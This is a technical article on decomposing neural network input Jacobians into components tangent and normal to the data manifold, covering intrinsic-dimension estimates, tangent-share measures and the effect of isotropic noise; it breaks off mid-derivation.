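# Decomposing Network Jacobians into Tangent and Normal Components of the Data Manifold

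## Input sensitivity and the data manifold

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and returns a list of scores, one for each class. Its input Jacobian at a given image is the matrix of first derivatives of those scores with respect to the input numbers. It describes how the scores change when the image changes by a tiny amount.

A network's response to a small change in its input depends on the direction of the change. Shifting a handwritten digit slightly to the left and adding faint noise to it can alter the pixels by the same total amount but affect the network's output scores very differently. Researchers use the geometry of the data to separate the two cases. If realistic images lie near a curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values, then any small change has a part along the surface (tangent) and a part perpendicular to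 it (normal), and the Jacobian splits in the same way.

### The input Jacobian

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3x₂ has partial derivatives 2x₁ and 3, so its Jacobian J at the point (1, 2) is the row (2, 3). A small step v = (v₁, v₂) from that point changes the output by about Jv = 2v₁ + 3v₂. For the step (0.01, 0), this approximation gives a change of 0.02, and the true change is 0.0201. A small step along (2, 3) increases the output most for its length, while one along (3, −2) hardly changes it.

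A network with d inputs and m outputs has a Jacobian with m rows and d columns. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so a network with one output per class has a 10 × 3,072 Jacobian. Programs often avoid building the full matrix because Jacobian-vector and vector-Jacobian products take less computation and are enough for most purposes.

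A Jacobian-vector product, Jv, gives the rate at which each output of the network changes as the input moves in a direction v. The program computes it in one forward pass by tracking, alongside each intermediate value, the rate at which that value changes along v. In the example, x₁² changes at the rate 2x₁v₁ and 3x₂ at the rate 3v₂, so their sum changes at the rate 2x₁v₁ + 3v₂.

A vector-Jacobian product, uᵀJ, starts from a weighting u of the outputs. The program runs the network forward, stores the intermediate values, and then applies the chain rule backwards from the output to the pixels. This is the backpropagation used in training, except that it ends at the inputs instead of the weights. In the example, it starts with 1 at the output, passes 1 to each of the two terms, multiplies by 2x₁ and by 3, and gives (2, 3). One backward pass gives the response of one combination of outputs to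 every input, so the full CIFAR-10 Jacobian takes ten backward passes, or 3,072 forward ones.

Two norms boil the matrix down to a single number. The spectral norm is the largest response that any step of length one can produce, to first order. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and it measures average sensitivity. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, give the short derivation. Add to the input a small Gaussian perturbation Δx with variance σ² in every coordinate. The coordinates are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms vanish from the expected squared response:

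E‖JΔx‖² = Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ² E[Δxⱼ²] = σ²‖J‖²_F

Suppose the Jacobian J has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Its spectral norm is 3 and its Frobenius norm is √10. The squared response to a unit step is 9 in the worst direction and 10/2 = 5 on average over all directions. For d inputs, the average is ‖J‖²_F/d, so it can be far below the worst case when d is large. With one output and 3,072 inputs, the two norms are equal, but the average squared response is only 1/3,072 of the worst case. Neither norm identifies the directions responsible, which requires some knowledge of the data.

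### The manifold hypothesis

An image in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values. If a handwritten 3 can only shift horizontally, shift vertically, and rotate, three numbers determine the whole image. The set of all such images is a three-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. The number of input coordinates, 784, is the ambient dimension d, and the number of independent directions in which the data vary, 3, is the intrinsic dimension k. Images with random pixel values look like static and essentially never lie on this surface.

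The manifold hypothesis extends this picture to real data. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) state it as a general assumption that probability mass concentrates near regions with far fewer dimensions than the space containing the data. They also assume that small moves along the manifold tend to preserve the class (a 3 rotated slightly is still a 3), and that a straight-line blend between two examples of different classes generally passes through a region where data are rare. Real data may not form a manifold at all, as a later section discusses.

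Photographs taken under controlled conditions come close to the toy case. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) uses 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each 64 × 64 pixels. Two parameters describe the camera position and one describes the lighting, so the expected intrinsic dimension is 3. Even in this easy case, the results from eight estimators ranged from 3.5 to 25.7, with most between 3.5 and 6.

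Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, ran a similar check on pictures of printed characters, applying up to four kinds of transformation (shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing). With five neighbours per point, their dimension estimate rose from 3.2 with no transformation to 5.9, 7.8, 8.8 and 9.4 as they added the transformations one at a time. The estimate rises with each transformation, as it should, but by a smaller amount each time. The last transformation adds only 0.6, although each should in principle add at least one dimension.

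### Tangent space, normal space and curvature

A circle of radius r around the origin of the plane illustrates the remaining terms. The plane has two coordinates, so d = 2. A point on the circle can only move forwards or backwards along it, so k = 1. At the rightmost point, the direction along the circle is vertical, so the tangent space is the line of vertical directions. The normal space is the line of horizontal directions, which are perpendicular to the circle there. Both spaces depend on the point, and a quarter of the way round the circle they are swapped.

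The tangent space at a point of the manifold has k dimensions, and the normal space has the other d − k. For the moving digit, these are 3 and 781. One of the three tangent directions is the image we get by subtracting the digit from a copy shifted very slightly to the right and dividing by the size of the shift. This image is bright along one side of each stroke and dark along the other.

The tangent space is a flat approximation to the manifold, and curvature determines how far it holds. A step of length t along the tangent line of a circle of radius r ends at a distance √(r² + t²) from the centre, which is about t²/(2r) too far out for small t. With r = 1, a step of 0.1 misses the circle by 0.005 and a step of 1 misses it by 0.41. The circle's curvature is 1/r, so a smaller circle allows only shorter steps. Similarly, adding a little of the bright-and-dark difference picture to the digit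 shifts the 3, but adding a lot smears its outline instead.

When data is perturbed with noise of standard deviation σ, tangent and normal parts are therefore meaningful only if σ is much smaller than the radius of curvature, which is one divided by the curvature (r for a circle). Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, write this condition as σ ≪ 1/κ, where κ is the largest curvature at the point, and use it in their proofs to treat the manifold as locally flat.

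A network's sensitivity to a small input change can depend on both the location of the input and the direction of the change. Novak and colleagues compared locations by moving through input space along ellipses, some of which passed through training images. They found that the Jacobian norm of a trained MNIST network was much smaller near those images. This result compares points on and off the manifold, but it does not show how the sensitivity at any one point divides between tangent and normal directions.

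### Measured dimensions of image datasets

Pope and colleagues produced the reference figures for real image collections. Their method, a maximum-likelihood estimator from the 2000s, relies on counting neighbours. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of data points inside; on a sheet it multiplies the number by four, and in k dimensions by 2ᵏ. If T_j is the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour, and the estimator uses n neighbours, the local estimate is

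k̂ = [ (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ log(T_n/T_j) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to n − 1.

When many dimensions are available, most neighbours sit at nearly the same distance, the logarithms are small, and the estimate is large.

Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) give newer estimates in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*. They compare the distances and angles between neighbours with those in simulated samples of known dimension, treating each class separately (two classes per dataset). The table shows their estimates, corrected for differences in contrast between images, alongside the 2021 figures. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and SVHN consists of photographed house numbers.

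| Dataset | Input coordinates | Whole dataset, 2021 | Single classes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 14–20 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9–19 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 32–34 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 39–59 |

Without the contrast correction, Huang and colleagues' dimension estimates drop to 16–21 for CIFAR-10 and 21–28 for ImageNet. They justify the correction with a simulation whose true dimension was 70. In the simulation, the uncorrected method returned 22.8 and the corrected one returned 66.7.

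Estimates of this kind tend to be too low, and the error grows with the true dimension. Halving the typical distance between neighbours in k dimensions takes 2ᵏ times as many samples, or about a million times as many for k = 20. The "nearest" neighbours in any realistic dataset are therefore far away. Huang and colleagues point out that neighbourhoods then span a sizeable fraction of the whole dataset's extent, which inflates the distance ratios and lowers the estimate. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) adds that many neighbourhoods reach the edge of the manifold unless the sample is large. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) so treat their own nearest-neighbour estimates as lower bounds. These are about 20 for a CIFAR-10 class and about 45 for photographs of a single kind of scene with 150,528 inputs.

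Experiments with a known answer bear this out:

- Pope and colleagues generated pictures of one dog breed with a network that turns 128 random numbers into an image. The estimates came out between 20 and 32, and they were practically the same when only 64 of the numbers were free to vary. (The 128 is a ceiling, so the true dimension may be lower.)
- They also added 2,560-dimensional noise to CIFAR-10, which guarantees at least that many dimensions. The highest estimate was 197.
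- Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, built artificial image sets with exactly 100 degrees of freedom. The neighbour method returned 34 to 40.
- In Yeats and colleagues' benchmark, neighbour methods missed a 128-dimensional manifold by about 80 dimensions.

According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), the ambient dimension has little effect on how far estimates fall below the true dimension. With the true dimension held at 50, two standard neighbour methods underestimated it by about the same amount however many coordinates the data had. Estimates tend to be lower bounds, but they can also be too high. In the dog-picture test with only 8 free numbers, Pope and colleagues' estimates went as high as 12.

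Methods based on diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise, give much larger estimates. For MNIST, Stanczuk and colleagues found between 66 dimensions (for the digit 1) and 152 (for the digit 9), where the neighbour method gave 13 or 14. The same diffusion method gave 98 and 100 for the artificial datasets with 100 degrees of freedom, which is a good reason to take it seriously. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) reports an average of about 130 for MNIST, using a different diffusion-based estimator. Diffusion-based methods can also fail. On a 32-dimensional torus in Yeats and colleagues' benchmark, some were off by around 30, while the neighbour methods were off by 3 to 5.

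Some evidence also supports low estimates of the dimension. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) reports earlier work in which a network compressed MNIST digits to fewer than 10 numbers and rebuilt them with little error. In Stanczuk and colleagues' compression test, the rebuilding error was still falling steeply at 13 or 14 numbers and levelled off only near their own estimate. The two results probably conflict less than they appear to, because the number of dimensions needed depends on how much fine detail is kept. The most extreme figure comes from *Spread Flows for Manifold Modelling* (2021), which puts CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, at about 2,700 dimensions out of 3,072. Pope and colleagues had put the same set at 9 to 26.

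For MNIST, k could plausibly be 10 or 150. Either way, the normal space has more than 600 of the 784 dimensions, and by most estimates the imbalance is even greater for larger photographs. A later section covers how to choose k when estimating a tangent space.

### What the labels leave open

Training data specify a network's output at points on or near the manifold, so they constrain how the output changes along the manifold but leave its changes in normal directions largely free. Suppose all training points lie on the circle of radius 1 and a function f fits every label. Then g = f + c(x₁² + x₂² − 1) fits them equally well for any number c, because the added term is zero everywhere on the circle. On the circle, f and g have the same tangent derivatives, but their derivatives in the outward normal direction differ by 2c. However many labels on the circle are available, c must be determined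 by the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure.

Real classifiers behave unexpectedly away from the data. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a standard CIFAR-10 classifier assigned it to a chosen class with over 90 per cent confidence. The resulting inputs spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, while real photographs of a class spread over about 10 by the same measure.

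## Splitting the Jacobian into tangent and normal parts

Each row of a Jacobian is the gradient of one output. This gradient is a vector in input space, with one entry per pixel. At a point on the data manifold, it has a tangent part and a normal part, as a small step does. Splitting every row this way splits the Jacobian into a tangent part and a normal part.

### The two projectors

Let U be a matrix with d rows and k columns, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the tangent space. The matrix P_T = UUᵀ keeps the tangent part of a vector and removes the rest, and P_N = I − P_T keeps the normal part. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use this pair of projectors on single gradients. Because the two projectors add up to the identity,

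J = J P_T + J P_N.

At the point (0.6, 0.8) on the unit circle, the direction along the circle is u = (−0.8, 0.6) and the outward direction is n = (0.6, 0.8). If a function has gradient (5, 0) there, it changes at the rate −4 along u and 3 along n. The tangent part of the gradient is therefore −4u = (3.2, −2.4), and the normal part is 3n = (1.8, 2.4). The two parts add up to (5, 0), and their squared lengths, 16 and 9, add up to 25, the squared length of the gradient.

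The squares add for every Jacobian. The squared Frobenius norm of J is the trace of JJᵀ, and expanding it gives

‖J‖²_F = ‖J P_T‖²_F + ‖J P_N‖²_F + 2 tr(J P_T P_N Jᵀ).

Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so P_T² = P_T. Therefore P_T P_N = P_T − P_T² = 0, and the last term vanishes.

For a single step, the squared responses to the tangent and normal parts need not add up to the squared response to the whole step. In the example, the step (0, 1) equals 0.6u + 0.8n. Its tangent part changes the output by −2.4 and its normal part by +2.4, so to first order the output does not change. The cross terms between the two parts cancel only on average over all directions, and the Frobenius norm measures the response averaged in this way.

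Spectral norms do not add either. Suppose the Jacobian again has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the manifold runs along the second coordinate. The tangent part has spectral norm 1, and the normal part and the whole matrix both have 3, but the squares of the parts sum to 10 rather than 9. In general, if the parts have spectral norms a and b, the norm of the whole lies between the larger of the two and √(a² + b²). It is at least as large as each part's norm because the whole matrix responds to a purely tangent or purely normal step exactly as the corresponding part does. It is at most √(a² + b²) because a unit step at an angle θ to the tangent space produces a response of at most a cos θ + b sin θ, which never exceeds that value. A network with a single output reaches this upper limit. With several outputs, there is no fixed way to divide the worst-case sensitivity into a tangent share and a normal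 share.

### Computing the split

Given some tangent vectors at a point, the computation has four steps:

1. Turn the tangent vectors into perpendicular unit vectors, for example with a QR decomposition, and store them as the columns of U.
2. Compute the Jacobian-vector product Ju for each column u. The k results form the matrix JU, with m rows and k columns.
3. Add up the squared entries of JU. The sum equals ‖J P_T‖²_F, because UᵀU = I.
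4. Compute ‖J‖²_F and subtract. The remainder is ‖J P_N‖²_F.

Skipping step 1 distorts the result because a tangent vector of length 2 would count four times. If the normal part is needed as a matrix and not just its size, it is J − (JU)Uᵀ.

The PyTorch function torch.func.jvp performs step 2. *Derivative-Informed Training of Neural Operators On-the-Fly via Sketched Tangent Consistency* (2026) uses it to check a trained model's derivatives along fixed random directions. *Poppy* (2026), which studies networks that estimate the orientation of surfaces in a photograph, feeds in vectors with a single non-zero entry, so each product returns one column of J. Feeding in a column of U instead returns one column of JU.

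For a ten-class classifier, ten backward passes give the full Jacobian, and multiplying it by U needs no more passes. Jacobian-vector products save work when the network has more outputs than the manifold has dimensions, for example when it outputs a whole image. The full Jacobian then takes too much computation, but the identity in the previous section gives its squared Frobenius norm as the average of ‖Jε‖² over Gaussian vectors ε with variance 1 in every coordinate.

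Subtraction is unreliable with such an estimate if nearly all of the sensitivity is tangent. If the normal part makes up 1 per cent of the total, an error of 5 per cent in the total is five times as large as the normal part. It is safer to remove the tangent part from each random vector, giving ε − U(Uᵀε), and then average the squared responses to what is left. This estimates ‖J P_N‖²_F directly.

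### Tangent share and per-direction ratio

Two different numbers can summarise the split. The tangent share is the tangent part's fraction of the total:

s = ‖J P_T‖²_F / ‖J‖²_F.

The per-direction ratio allows for the fact that there are usually many more normal directions than tangent ones:

R = (‖J P_T‖²_F / k) / (‖J P_N‖²_F / (d − k)).

If the mean squared sensitivity is N per normal direction, it is RN per tangent direction. The tangent total is then kRN and the normal total is (d − k)N, and so

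s = kR / (kR + d − k).

When the network is equally sensitive to all directions on average, R = 1 and s = k/d, which is also the average share for a random direction.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, built a set of 32 × 32 digit images with k = 10 and d = 1,024. Suppose the tangent component of a gradient at one of these images is 30 per cent as long as the gradient itself. The tangent share is then 0.3² = 0.09, an average of 0.009 for each of the ten tangent directions. The 1,014 normal directions share the remaining 0.91, an average of about 0.0009 each, so R is about 10. The average squared sensitivity is therefore about ten times as high in a tangent direction as in a normal one, but 91 per cent of the total squared sensitivity is normal.

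The same paper also enlarges these digits to 256 × 256 pixels, which leaves k at 10 but raises d to 65,536. The table shows how R and s relate in both cases.

| R | s for d = 1,024 | √s for d = 1,024 | s for d = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.30 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Tangent shares from images of different sizes are thus hard to compare without knowing k and d. Two networks with the same R can have very different shares, and vice versa.

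Some papers report √s instead of s. Bordt and colleagues' "fraction in tangent space" divides the length of the projected gradient by the length of the whole gradient, so it would be 0.3 in the example. A reader who mistook 0.3 for s would calculate an R of about 43 instead of 10. Squaring a published average of √s does not generally give the average of s. If half the images have √s = 0.1 and half have 0.5, the average is 0.3 and its square is 0.09, but the average of s is 0.13.

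Srinivas and colleagues define alignment through the normal share, 1 − s, which is 0.91 in the example. They prove that for very small Gaussian noise it equals the mean squared response to the normal part of the noise divided by the mean squared response to all of it. They also note that this measure compares off-manifold with on-manifold sensitivity. In the example, the ratio is 0.91/0.09, or about 10, in favour of the normal part. R is also about 10, but it favours the tangent directions, and the similar size is a coincidence. An experiment that projects noise without rescaling it compares the total responses to the two parts, while one that rescales the tangent and normal perturbations to equal length measures R.

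Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, apply s to the activity of a hidden layer instead of the input. Their "manifold" is a single flat subspace per layer, found by principal component analysis. They estimate a gradient by adding noise to the layer and correlating it with changes in the output, and ask whether restricting the noise to the subspace helps. With n noise samples, the expected squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about n/(n + d + 1) for isotropic noise and sn/(n + k + 1) for restricted noise. When n is small, restricted noise therefore gives better estimates if s > k/d, which is the same condition as R > 1.

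With s = 0.09, k = 10 and d = 1,024, ten samples give 0.043 for restricted noise and 0.010 for isotropic noise. Isotropic noise matches restricted noise after about 90 samples, because the restricted estimate cannot recover the 91 per cent of the gradient that is normal. A high R makes the tangent directions a good place to start, but they can supply at most a fraction s of the gradient.

### What each part depends on

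The tangent part of the Jacobian, J P_T, depends only on the function's values on the manifold. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (Tiwari and Konidaris, 2023) defines a tangent vector v at a point x as the velocity of a curve that stays on the manifold and passes through x. By the chain rule, Jv is the rate at which the output changes along that curve, so it depends only on values on the manifold. Two functions that agree everywhere on the manifold therefore have the same J P_T.

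Restricting a function to the manifold also changes its direction of steepest ascent, as Tiwari and Konidaris point out. In the circle example, the function rises fastest in the direction (1, 0), at a rate of 5. Along the circle, it rises fastest in the direction (0.8, −0.6), at a rate of 4. This is the direction of the projected gradient.

The normal part depends on how the function extends beyond the manifold, as the previous section showed by adding a term that is zero on the circle. To see the effect on s, let f̃ = f + c(r − 1), where r is the distance from the centre, so that the added term is a multiple of the signed distance from the circle. The gradient of r − 1 is the outward unit vector n, so the normal derivative becomes 3 + c while the tangent derivative stays at −4. The tangent share is

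s = 16 / (16 + (3 + c)²).

It is 0.64 for c = 0, 1 for c = −3, and 0.09 for c = 10, although all three functions agree on the circle.

In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) show how someone could exploit this. In their example, a bank scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender, 0.1 on income and 0 on taxes paid. The tax rate is fixed at 0.4, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant. The bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decisions. The gradient then changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), which makes gender look irrelevant, and s falls from above 0.99 to less than one in a million. Projecting either gradient onto the tangent plane gives about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), in which gender is the main factor.

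Anders and colleagues prove a general version for curved manifolds. Any smooth function on the manifold has a smooth extension to the whole input space with any chosen normal derivatives that vary smoothly from point to point. They first work near one point, in coordinates that flatten the manifold so that the last d − k coordinates are zero on it. There they define the extension as the function's value at the corresponding point on the manifold, plus each of these extra coordinates multiplied by the derivative wanted in that direction. They then blend the local extensions using smooth weights that add up to one. The local extensions all have the same value on the manifold, so the changes in the weights cancel out there and the blended function has the chosen derivatives.

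Real networks are flexible enough to come close to this. The same authors retrained image classifiers so that their gradients formed a picture of the number 42, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2 per cent.

The theorem assumes agreement on the whole manifold, but a training set contains only finitely many points. Suppose the training points are N evenly spaced points on the circle, at angles 2πj/N for j = 0 to N − 1. Adding a·sin(Nθ) to the function leaves its values at these points unchanged but changes the tangent derivative at each of them by aN. The training labels alone therefore do not fix the tangent part either. Unlike a change in the normal part, however, this change could be detected with new on-manifold data, because the function would give wrong outputs at test points between the training points.

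Kang and colleagues call the response to perturbations off a hidden layer's manifold "essentially undefined" and attribute that response to the random starting weights. They point out that each gradient descent update to a layer's weight matrix is an error signal multiplied by the layer's input, so the learned part of the weights lies in the span of the inputs the layer received during training.

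Suppose, for example, that one corner pixel is 0 in every training image. The updates to the first-layer weights attached to that pixel are always zero, so without a penalty on large weights, those weights keep their random starting values. The Jacobian then has arbitrary entries for that pixel. This argument applies only to directions perpendicular to every training input. Inputs from a curved manifold can span far more than k dimensions, so training can change the response in many directions that are normal at one point but not at others.

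### Dependence on the inner product

Which directions are perpendicular to the data manifold depends on how one measures lengths and angles in input space. The usual choice treats every pixel value as a coordinate with the same unit. Rescaling a coordinate changes the split into tangent and normal parts, even though the data and the function stay the same.

Suppose the data lie on the line x₂ = x₁ in the plane and the function is f = x₁, with gradient (1, 0). The tangent direction is (1, 1)/√2, and the share s is 0.5. If we measure the second coordinate in units a tenth as large, then z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 10x₂. The data lie on z₂ = 10z₁, the tangent direction is (1, 10)/√101, and the gradient is still (1, 0), so the share falls to 1/101, or about 0.01. With units ten times as large, it would be 100/101, or about 0.99.

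The tangent space is the same set of directions in every case, because it consists of velocities of curves on the manifold, but the normal space changes. In the original coordinates, the normal direction is (1, −1). After the first rescaling, the direction perpendicular to the data is (10, −1), which corresponds to (100, −1) in the original coordinates. More generally, if the inner product of two vectors u and v is uᵀGv for a symmetric positive-definite matrix G, the normal space consists of all v with uᵀGv = 0 for every tangent u. The first rescaling corresponds to G = diag(1, 100).

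Image preprocessing often rescales pixels in this way, for example by dividing the red, green and blue channels by different standard deviations. The split then depends on whether one differentiates with respect to the original or the rescaled pixels. Multiplying all pixels by the same number or adding a constant to them changes neither s nor R. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that compute the same function of MNIST digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and finds identical gradients.

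Pixel distance is a conventional choice, and other measures of change may suit some questions better. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) measures sensitivity relative to a chosen set of coordinates, which may be pixels, positions on a data manifold or the settings of an experiment. For the moving digit, one could measure the response per degree of rotation. This measurement would have no normal part, because changing the angle keeps the image on the manifold.

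### Dependence on the chosen output

Classifiers usually compute one unrestricted score per class, called a logit, and turn the logits f₁, …, f_m into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(fᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). The Jacobian of the logits can split into tangent and normal parts very differently from the Jacobian of the probabilities.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this number can vary with the input. Adding any smooth function g(x) to every logit adds the gradient of g to every row of the logit Jacobian, but doesn't change the probabilities or the gradients of the training loss. Unlike the change to f̃ above, this one can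 alter the tangent part of the logit Jacobian as well as the normal part, and it preserves the probabilities everywhere, not just on the manifold.

The split can differ greatly between the logits and the probabilities, as a two-class example shows. Let t be a tangent coordinate and n a normal one, and let the logits be t + 5n and −t + 5n. The logit Jacobian has rows (1, 5) and (−1, 5), so s = 2/52, or about 0.04. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, 2t, so they have s = 1. If the logits are 5t + n and 5t − n instead, s is about 0.96 for the logits and 0 for the probabilities.

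This can happen in a full-size network. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered an ImageNet classifier so that heatmaps computed from its logits highlighted the upper left corner of a photograph instead of the relevant objects. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. Nothing in ordinary training pushes a network toward such a distortion, and Srinivas and Fleuret remark that the logit gradients of ordinary networks are surprisingly well structured. They still recommend that tests based on changing pixels measure probabilities or accuracy instead of logits alone.

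Probabilities have a different problem because their gradients shrink as the network becomes confident. With two classes, the gradient of p₁ is p₁(1 − p₁) times the gradient of f₁ − f₂. This factor is 0.25 when p₁ = 0.5 and about 0.001 when p₁ = 0.999. It scales the tangent and normal parts equally, so it does not change s at a single image. But if a researcher sums squared norms over many images before dividing, one image with p₁ = 0.5 can count as much as 60,000 images with p₁ = 0.999. Differences between logits avoid both problems, since g cancels out of them and they do not flatten when the network is confident.

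Anders et al. and Bordt et al. differentiate the scores before the softmax, while the models of Srinivas et al. output probabilities. Their published measurements are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same dataset.

### Encoders with purely tangent or purely normal Jacobians

Training can push the split to either extreme on the same data. In *MaDeL*, Kim, Ye and Kim (2026) add random noise δ to a data point x and feed the sum to an encoder, a network that outputs a list of features. One decoder has to reconstruct the clean x from one group of features, and a second decoder has to reconstruct δ from the other group. In the ideal case, the Jacobian rows of the clean-data features lie entirely in the tangent space (s = 1), and those of the noise features lie entirely in the normal space (s = 0).

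The reason is easiest to see for data on a flat subspace. In a direction where the data have variance λ and the noise has variance σ², the best linear estimate of the clean value is the noisy value multiplied by λ/(λ + σ²). The best linear estimate of the noise is the noisy value multiplied by σ²/(λ + σ²). With σ = 0.1, in a tangent direction with λ = 1, the factor is 0.99 for the clean value and 0.01 for the noise. In a normal direction, λ = 0 and the factors are exactly 0 and 1.

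Each group has a limited number of features, so the error is lowest when the clean-data features cover the directions with the largest data variance and the noise features cover those with the smallest. Kim and colleagues prove that the optimal encoders do this, provided there are no more clean-data features than tangent directions and no more noise features than normal directions. For curved manifolds, the result holds approximately, in the limit of small noise and a small neighbourhood.

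The added noise is essential to the argument. An encoder trained to reproduce clean data from clean inputs never receives an input displaced in a normal direction, so its training objective does not constrain its response to one. With noisy inputs, the objective penalises any response to a normal displacement that affects the reconstruction of x.

Kim and colleagues tested the prediction on a helix-shaped curve on a sphere, placed in a 513-dimensional space, where they knew the tangent and normal spaces. They report that, across four noise levels from 0 to 0.1, the ratio of tangent to normal "Jacobian energy" ranged from 15.88 to 45.04 for the clean-data features and from 0.02 to 0.04 for the noise features. If these are ratios of totals, the tangent share was 0.94 to 0.98 for the clean-data features and 0.02 to 0.04 for the noise features. If they are per-direction ratios, a ratio of 15.88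 gives a tangent share of only 0.03, because there are one tangent direction and 512 normal ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that the energy concentrates in complementary directions, which fits the ratio of totals.

Even on that reading, the clean-data features are not purely tangent. Kim and colleagues list several things that can mix the tangent and normal parts, including noise that is not small, strong curvature and imperfect training. The number of features may also have contributed, since the encoder had three clean-data features for a curve with one tangent direction, which is more than the theorem allows.

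## Which directions isotropic noise tests

The simplest test of sensitivity is to add random noise to an input and record how much the output changes, because this requires neither derivatives nor an estimate of the manifold. In a high-dimensional space, nearly all of the noise is normal to the manifold, but the small tangent component can still cause most of the change in output. The test therefore does not necessarily measure sensitivity to leaving the manifold.

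### How much of the noise is tangent

Let ε be a Gaussian vector with variance σ² in each of d coordinates. Its distribution stays the same under any rotation, so we can rotate the axes until the first k span the tangent space. By symmetry, each coordinate contributes 1/d of the squared length on average, so the tangent part contributes k/d on average.

Divided by σ², the squared length of the noise's tangent part is a sum A of k squared standard Gaussian variables, and that of its normal part is an independent sum B of d − k such squares. A and B are chi-squared variables, so the tangent part's share of the total squared length, A/(A + B), has a Beta(k/2, (d − k)/2) distribution. *Wilkinson's bus* (2019) notes that this holds for any k-dimensional subspace. The variance of this share is 2k(d − k)/(d²(d + 2)), which *Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics*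 also gives.

In the digit images of Bordt and colleagues, with k = 10 and d = 1,024, the tangent fraction of the noise averages 0.0098 with a standard deviation of 0.0043. It lies between about 0.3 and 2 per cent in 95 per cent of draws. With σ = 0.1, the typical (root-mean-square) displacements are

- tangent: σ√k = 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32
- normal: σ√(d − k) = 0.1 × √1,014 ≈ 3.18.

The noise vector makes an angle of about 84° with the tangent space, and about 89° in the enlarged 256 × 256 version of the same digits. Bordt and colleagues describe random noise as orthogonal to the image manifold with high probability, which is a fair approximation at these sizes.

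The typical displacement in any single direction, however, is 0.1, whether tangent or normal. The normal part is ten times as long as the tangent part only because it spans 1,014 directions rather than 10.

### The response to the noise

As the first section showed, the expected squared response to small noise is σ²‖J‖²_F. To see which part of the noise causes it, write ε = P_T ε + P_N ε and expand:

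E‖Jε‖² = E‖J P_T ε‖² + E‖J P_N ε‖² + 2 E[(J P_T ε)ᵀ(J P_N ε)].

The noise has covariance σ²I, so the first two terms are σ²‖J P_T‖²_F and σ²‖J P_N‖²_F. The cross term equals 2σ² tr(J P_N P_T Jᵀ), which is zero because P_N P_T = 0. The tangent part of the noise therefore accounts for the tangent share s of the expected squared response. This share depends on the network, although the tangent part makes up k/d of the noise's expected squared norm for every network.

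The result holds only for noise with the same variance in every direction. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, shows that no other covariance makes the noise response equivalent to the Frobenius norm. For noise with mean zero and covariance Σ, the expected squared response is tr(JΣJᵀ). If the network has one output with a unit-length gradient u, this is uᵀΣu, which is the same for every u only if Σ is a multiple of the identity. The noise need not be Gaussian, and randomly adding +σ or −σ to each pixel works equally well.

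Clipping the noisy image back to the range of valid pixel values breaks the condition. A black pixel can only become brighter, so the clipped noise there has a mean of 0.4σ and half the mean square of unclipped noise. If 800 pixels of a digit image are black and σ = 0.1, the average brightening of the background is a fixed vector of length 1.1, and part of the measured response comes from this brightening.

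The identity also holds only on average, and single draws vary widely. For a network with one output, Jε is a Gaussian random variable, so the average of n squared responses has a relative standard error of √(2/n). Reducing this error to 5 per cent takes 800 noise samples.

### From normal noise to a normal response

Even when isotropic noise is almost entirely normal to the data manifold, the network's response to it may not be, so the size of the response does not necessarily measure sensitivity to leaving the manifold.

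The first premise is true whenever k is much smaller than d. In the digit example, 99 per cent of the squared length lies in the normal directions.

The second premise depends on the per-direction ratio R. The normal fraction of the response is

1 − s = 1 / (1 + kR/(d − k)).

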